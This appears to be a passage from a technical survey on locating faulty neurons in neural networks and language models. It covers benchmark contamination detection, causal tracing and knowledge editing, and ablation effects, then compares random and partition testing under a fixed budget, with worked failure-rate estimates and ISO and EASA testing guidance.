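Zhu and colleagues used this method to study contamination, where a model's training data include a benchmark's questions. The fault is in the data, and it is hard to detect from single outputs because the memorised answers are correct. It becomes clear only when the model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty.

They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 and Mistral, some on questions from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and some on other material. They first looked for neurons whose activations differed most between contaminated and clean models. They then replaced neurons' activations with those of the original base model and scored the result by

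$$C = (a_{\text{con}}-a'_{\text{con}})+1-(a_{\text{clean}}-a'_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy before the patch and $a'$ accuracy after it. A high score means that the patch lowers the contaminated model's accuracy but leaves the clean model's accuracy intact. To save time, Zhu and colleagues tested neurons in groups of 512 neighbours. They selected about 5,000 neurons, which is 1.4% of those in Llama 2 and 1.1% in Mistral. That is only about ten groups, so the causal test did not identify individual neurons.

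| Llama 2 fine-tuned on | Accuracy before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| GSM8K test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| GSM8K test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |

The patch removed most of the inflated score. It also worked on models that Zhu and colleagues contaminated with another mathematics benchmark, MAWPS, lowering accuracy from 83.2% to 38.5%. The method requires the base model, which the researchers assume is clean.

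The patch may undo real learning as well as shortcuts, because its activations come from a model without the extra training. Patching lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in the model trained on GSM8K's legitimate training questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the benchmark's format, but the model had also improved from 16.7% to 24.6% on a separate set of problems. On MAWPS, patching models that had not trained on it raised their accuracy by up to 5.4 points in some cases and lowered it by up to 3.7 in others. The selected neurons differed greatly between architectures, so a tester would have to search again for each architecture.

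### Locating a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues found that tracing where GPT-J carries a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will change it. They tested 652 facts in the model, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. They also looked at ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. ROME's layer is chosen using tracing results averaged over many facts, but edits at that layer worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

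Part of the explanation is that tracing had little variation to predict, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods and measures of success. Tracing was somewhat more informative when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, which is close to what tracing measures.

Later results depend on the model and the editing method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the strength of tracing effects correlated closely with editing success in one model (0.98) but much less in another (0.33), where edits worked across a wide range of layers. In *Behemoth* (2026), patching identified the best layers for ROME but not for fine-tuning, which preserved more accuracy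 when it changed the last layers. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that tracing effects peaked in early layers, but editing those layers damaged general abilities, so its developers edited middle layers in two Llama models.

The traced location can also depend on the wording. For three sentences about the Eiffel Tower that should all end in "Paris", *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found the strongest effect at layers 16, 12 and 20. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects a range of neighbouring layers, which is less sensitive to wording than a single layer. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes the parts of a model that are involved in an answer from the parts where stored information can be edited, and supplements tracing by transplanting weights between models.

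In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ask the reverse question, whether a successful edit confirms a location. They used an earlier method to pick, from a model's 1,024 attention heads, the 16 whose activations best separate true from false answers. Shifting those heads' outputs by a simple rule made the model more truthful, but shifting 16 random heads usually did not. The same kind of control supported Arachne and SHARPEN.

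When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best change for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked equally well alone, although none of the five separated true from false answers particularly well. A random baseline can therefore fail because the search is too weak to find a good change in the random heads, even though one exists. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some connection with what the model represents as true.

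### When other parts seem to compensate

Ablation, which means removing a component, can be misleading in a different way. Researchers have often found that when they remove an important component, later ones compensate by starting to support the answer. When this happens, the drop in performance understates what the removed component did.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components do not switch to a new role when an earlier one is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score for "true", and a later neuron always subtracts a third of what the first one adds. Together they add 2. Removing the first neuron also removes the later one's subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The later neuron, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, has followed the same rule throughout, even though it appears to have made up for part of the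 loss.

They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. The experimenters varied the signal $\lambda$ from these neurons between its normal value (+1) and its value for the opposite statement (−1), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the correct answer:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

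A straight line fitted to the response at three values predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is evidence against components that switch on only after a loss, because their response should bend at some point. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This ratio may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that visibly promote or suppress words related to truth. They studied only one task with a one-word answer, so the results do not rule out real backups elsewhere, such as two neurons that do the same job.

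The same analysis shows why setting a neuron to zero does not remove it neutrally. If its activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one, the neutral value is 4. Zero is on the same side of neutral as the false statement's value but four times as far away, so it strongly signals "false". CARE has the same problem when it fixes neurons at an arbitrary value.

A method that looks for neurons whose removal fixes failures can also wrongly flag a counterweight when the fault is elsewhere in the model. Suppose the two neurons contribute 3 and −1 on a true statement, and a badly trained part of the model contributes −2.5. The total is −0.5, so the model wrongly answers "false". Removing the counterweight raises the total to 0.5 and corrects the answer, even though the counterweight was working as usual.

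### Which results from image networks carry over

Large language models clearly show the same weak link between coverage and errors, the same sensitivity to thresholds and the same dependence of NLC on test order. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models from 110 million to seven billion parameters. RACC's advantage over neuron criteria also held in a model with 13 billion parameters. Some older criteria become impractical in models this large. Ren and colleagues left out those that count every combination of active and inactive neurons within a group or along a path, because the number of combinations grows too quickly.

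The evidence that located neurons are better repair targets applies less well to large language models. Selected weights far outperformed random ones in RepTran's image transformer, but Wang and Veitch's result is a reason to repeat such comparisons with a stronger search. Editing experiments confirm that changes in any of several places can often change a model's answer, as they could in small image networks. Language models have found planted damage in their own weights, but that damage was unusually visible, so the finding does not settle whether located neurons are better repair targets.

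None of these studies generated text to activate suspicious neurons, so language models have no results directly comparable to those of DeepFault and SUNTest. Ren and colleagues' generator could be adapted to do this by keeping the altered texts that activate suspicious neurons or directions instead of those that raise coverage. This would require access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial model normally do not have.

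## How to divide a fixed number of tests

A tester with a list of suspicious neurons has to decide how many tests to use on them and how many on the rest of the network. Software engineers faced a similar decision with ordinary programs in the 1980s. They compared random testing, which draws inputs from the whole input range, with partition testing, which divides the range into regions and takes some tests from each. A neural network's inputs can be divided into two regions, one with the inputs that activate suspicious neurons and one with all the others.

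### Testing by region and testing at random

If a program fails on a share $\theta$ of all inputs, $n$ random tests reveal at least one failure with probability

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n$$

If region $i$ has a failure rate of $\theta_i$ and receives $n_i$ tests, the probability is

$$P_{\text{regions}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

The lamp network shows how much the choice of regions matters. It fails on one input in 32 overall, on one in 16 when the right lamp is brighter, and on one in four when $h_3$ is active. With ten tests, the chances are:

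| How the tester spends ten tests | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random over the whole range | 27.2% |
| Five with each lamp brighter | 27.6% |
| Nine with the left lamp brighter, one with the right | 6.3% |
| Five that activate $h_3$, five that do not | 76.3% |
| Ten that activate $h_3$ | 94.4% |

Dividing the range evenly according to which lamp is brighter gains almost nothing, and putting most of the tests in the wrong half is much worse than having no plan. Dividing the range by $h_3$ helps because it puts half the tests in the eighth of the range that contains every failure.

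Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, found to their field's surprise that random testing could often be more efficient than partition testing. They simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 regions, with one partition test in each. A region had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5%. When Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the simulation with 25 regions, partition testing had a 68% chance of finding a failure and random testing 58%. About 32 random tests would have matched the 25 partition tests, so random testing is better if working out the regions takes more effort than running seven more tests.

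Hamlet and Taylor then varied the number of regions, the number of tests in each, and how uniformly the inputs in a region succeeded or failed. In these variations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by region. The gap widened, to 71% for testing by region against 48% for random testing, when they made the regions with high failure rates smaller, so that random inputs rarely reached them.

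Another of their models had 25 regions, and random inputs hardly ever reached 20 of them. The program failed on one in 100,000 inputs overall, so 25 random tests had a 0.025% chance of finding a failure. One test per region had an 18% chance if those 20 regions failed on 1% of their inputs, but if they never failed, the chance was 0.005%, a fifth of that for random testing. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains only by sampling more heavily where failures can occur. They saw this as a problem for most coverage methods, which divide up the inputs without regard to where failures are likely.

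"Suspicion testing" gives extra tests to routines that are likely to cause trouble, such as those written by the least experienced programmer, those that have failed before, and those that a designer feels uneasy about. Targeted testing of a neural network follows the same idea, but uses a calculated ranking to decide which parts are suspect.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed mathematically in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that equal-sized regions with equal numbers of tests never do worse than random testing, according to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001). The even split by brighter lamp is an example of such a division. Other divisions can be many times worse than random testing if they put few tests where the failures are.

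Later work extended this to regions of different sizes. Giving each region tests in proportion to its size can't do worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, and no other rule guarantees this for every program. The gain was small in experiments on programs with planted errors, where a version with one test in each of many equal regions improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most. However, *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect.

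The proportional rule assumes that the tester knows nothing about where the failures are. A good ranking of neurons provides some of that knowledge, so a tester who has one can reasonably give up the guarantee for a larger expected gain.

### A budget of 1,000 tests

Suppose that inputs that activate the suspicious neurons make up 5% of what a network receives in use, and that it fails on 20% of them. It fails on 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then

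$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 1.95\%$$

The table compares four ways to divide 1,000 tests. The last column is for a rare fault that causes a failure on one in 1,000 inputs outside the suspicious region.

| Suspicious region / rest | Expected failures | Chance of any failure in the rest | Chance of finding the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in use (about 50 / 950) | 19.5 | over 99.9% | 61% |
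| 500 / 500 | 105 | 99% | 39% |
| 800 / 200 | 162 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 / 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% |

Putting every test in the targeted region finds ten times as many failures as distributing the tests in the same proportions as real use. But 49% of the failures users would meet lie outside that region (0.95 percentage points of the 1.95% failure rate), so the tester would see none of them.

The 200 failures may also share one cause. If they do, 20 targeted tests would have a 99% chance of revealing it. If the region contained five separate faults, each causing failures on 4% of its inputs, 100 tests would have about a 92% chance of revealing all five. Several hundred more tests in the region would mostly repeat known failures. They would still be useful for retraining or for checking a repair, but moving them to the rest of the inputs would miss few faults in the region.

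The split also determines how many failures testers miss if the ranking is wrong. If the network never failed in the suspicious region, 800 tests there and 200 elsewhere would find two failures on average, while 1,000 tests distributed like the inputs in actual use would find 9.5.

These figures don't account for how serious each failure is. Hamlet and Taylor point out that a catastrophic failure may be so rare that random tests would not find it before users did. They recommend defining a region of inputs around such a failure and testing it deliberately. For example, a tester might reserve some tests for inputs with pedestrians, regardless of how the neurons are ranked.

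### Estimating how often the network fails in use

With 800 targeted tests and 200 others, 162 of the 1,000 tests fail on average. That is 16.2%, about eight times the true failure rate, because the tests over-represent the suspicious region. Weighting each region by its share of use, $w_i$, corrects this. If $f_i$ of the $n_i$ tests in region $i$ fail, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i} = 0.05 \times \frac{160}{800} + 0.95 \times \frac{2}{200} = 1.95\%$$

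The tester can find the weights without labels by running a large sample of inputs from actual use through the network and counting how many activate the suspicious neurons. About 16,000 such inputs would contain 800 from the suspicious region, and the tester would label only the 1,000 chosen as tests.

The tests in each region must be a random sample of the inputs that occur there in use. DeepFault and SUNTest alter images to activate suspicious neurons, so the share of their images that fail depends on the alterations and cannot go into this formula. The regions also must not overlap, but they would if each suspicious neuron had its own region, because one input can activate several neurons. Giving each combination of active neurons its own region would avoid this, but ten neurons have up to 1,024 combinations. Using two regions is simpler, one where at least one suspicious neuron is active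 and one where none is.

A split that finds many failures may still give a poor estimate of the failure rate. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value. It is 0.67 percentage points for the 800/200 split, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 random tests, because only 200 tests cover the 95% of use outside the suspicious region. With 500 tests in each region, the error is 0.43 points, as good as random testing, and the tests find five times as many failures. The most precise split is about 175 to 825, with an error of 0.36 points and 43 expected failures. A tester would have to guess the failure rates to calculate the best split in advance, but a small first round of tests could provide rough values.

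If a region gets no tests, no weighting can recover the overall failure rate. Chen, Tse and Yu give $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ as the highest failure rate consistent with $n$ successful random tests at a confidence of $1-\alpha$. Even if 200 random tests in the untargeted 95% of use all succeed, the failure rate there could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, so these failures could still affect 1.4% of all inputs.

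High neuron coverage doesn't provide such an estimate, because it records only whether any test activated a neuron, while the weights depend on how often inputs in use activate it. Two earlier suites, each with three lamp readings, both had full coverage, but one had a failure rate of one in three and the other had a rate of zero. The true rate is one in 32.

Hamlet and Taylor make a similar point about releasing software. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests, with inputs drawn as they occur in actual use. One successful test in each of 100 regions supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. They especially distrust a release test made up of tests originally written for debugging. Once programmers have fixed the faults those tests exposed, there is no reason to think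 passing them means much about other inputs.

### What localisation costs

*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* describes the general trade-off: more analysis can produce more effective tests, but it takes time the tester could have spent running simpler ones. In the budget example, localisation could use as much of the budget as 900 tests, and the remaining 100 targeted tests would still find slightly more failures than 1,000 random ones. If the suspicious region failed on only 2% of its inputs, localisation would have to use less of the budget than about 475 tests for targeted testing to find more failures than random testing.

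Computing may be a small part of the work when people have to label the tests. DeepFault's ranking for one MNIST network relied on about 340 known failures. At a failure rate of 1.95%, a tester would have to label about 17,400 inputs to find that many. A team can avoid this labelling if it already has a large labelled test set or if it uses SUNTest, which relies on failures on the training data.

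Retraining changes the weights, so the old ranking may no longer apply, and the suspicious region's share of use and failure rate may also change. The tester can run the new network on the old labelled inputs and count the failures again without new labels. But if those inputs were part of the retraining data, the network may get them right only because it was trained on them, so the new count would be poor evidence of how it handles new inputs. Localising again also takes computing time. At SUNTest's 31 to 167 minutes per network, ten retrained versions would take between 5 and 28 hours.

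After retraining, testing that still targets the old suspicious region can find fewer failures than untargeted testing. For example, if retraining lowers the failure rate in that region from 20% to 0.5% and leaves the rate elsewhere at 1%, running 800 tests in the region and 200 elsewhere finds six failures on average. Running 1,000 tests on inputs distributed as they are in actual use finds almost ten.

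### Failures that nobody has seen

Localisation is partly circular, because the tester needs failures to find the faulty neurons and then uses those neurons to find failures. This works well for finding more failures of a known kind but provides little information about other kinds.

Counting methods can steer tests away from an undiscovered fault. If a neuron has never been active during a known failure, $a_f$ is zero, and Tarantula, Ochiai and D* all give it a score of zero. A faulty neuron whose failures nobody has seen therefore ranks at the bottom, together with healthy ones. This can easily happen with rare faults, since a fault that causes a failure on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of causing none in 1,000 random tests.

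CARE and Arachne also depend on prior knowledge. CARE needs a measure of the misbehaviour before it can rank neurons, and Arachne needs failing inputs. A tester therefore cannot use either tool to locate the source of a type of misbehaviour they have not thought of.

Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing regions around known faults to the cartoonist Walt Kelly's joke about an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. A region drawn this way will always look well chosen if the tester judges it by the failures used to draw it. A fairer check uses failures the tester kept out of the localisation, preferably from a random sample of use.

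Tests outside the suspicious region therefore also serve to supply new failures for the next round of localisation. A single failure there may be more useful than the hundredth in the suspicious region. A tester could distribute these tests using a simple procedure that Chen, Tse and Yu describe. It gives every region one test, then gives each further test to the region with the fewest tests for its size. With regions of 60, 30 and 10 inputs and six tests, it assigns three, two and one. The regions could be image classes or lighting conditions, neither of which depends on known failures.

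### What standards ask for

ISO's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020) includes neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as activated if its value exceeds zero. A version with a threshold between 0 and 1, like the one Pei and colleagues used, is called "threshold coverage" instead. Sign change coverage requires each neuron to take both a positive and a negative value across the tests, with zero counted as negative. The document is a technical report rather than an international standard. ISO uses technical reports for information such as the state of the art.

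The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, criticises the guidelines in *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software* for giving each coverage measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid the measures are for different inputs or network designs. It also points out that the definition of an activated neuron does not work for the sigmoid activation function, whose output is always above zero. Any single test would reach 100% neuron coverage in a network built only from sigmoid neurons. The institute advises auditors not to require the document.

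ISO's *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) bases the choice of tests on risk. Testers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it would be, and set priorities accordingly. They can use historical information to estimate likelihood, which would presumably include known failures. This resembles suspicion testing, with severity added. For unit tests, ISO says that techniques based on a program's structure apply to the code beneath the level of the AI model, rather than to the model as a whole. It treats tests of the model as a separate level and calls for repeating them periodically once the system is in use.

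*Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. By June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) had cited an Issue 3. EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

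*Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws on EASA's guidance for its idea of coverage, which concerns a system's inputs. Applicants have to define and verify the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a landing system, these might include visibility and the angle of approach. Testing every combination of conditions would sample every region, but estimating the failure rate would still require knowing how often each combination occurs in flight.
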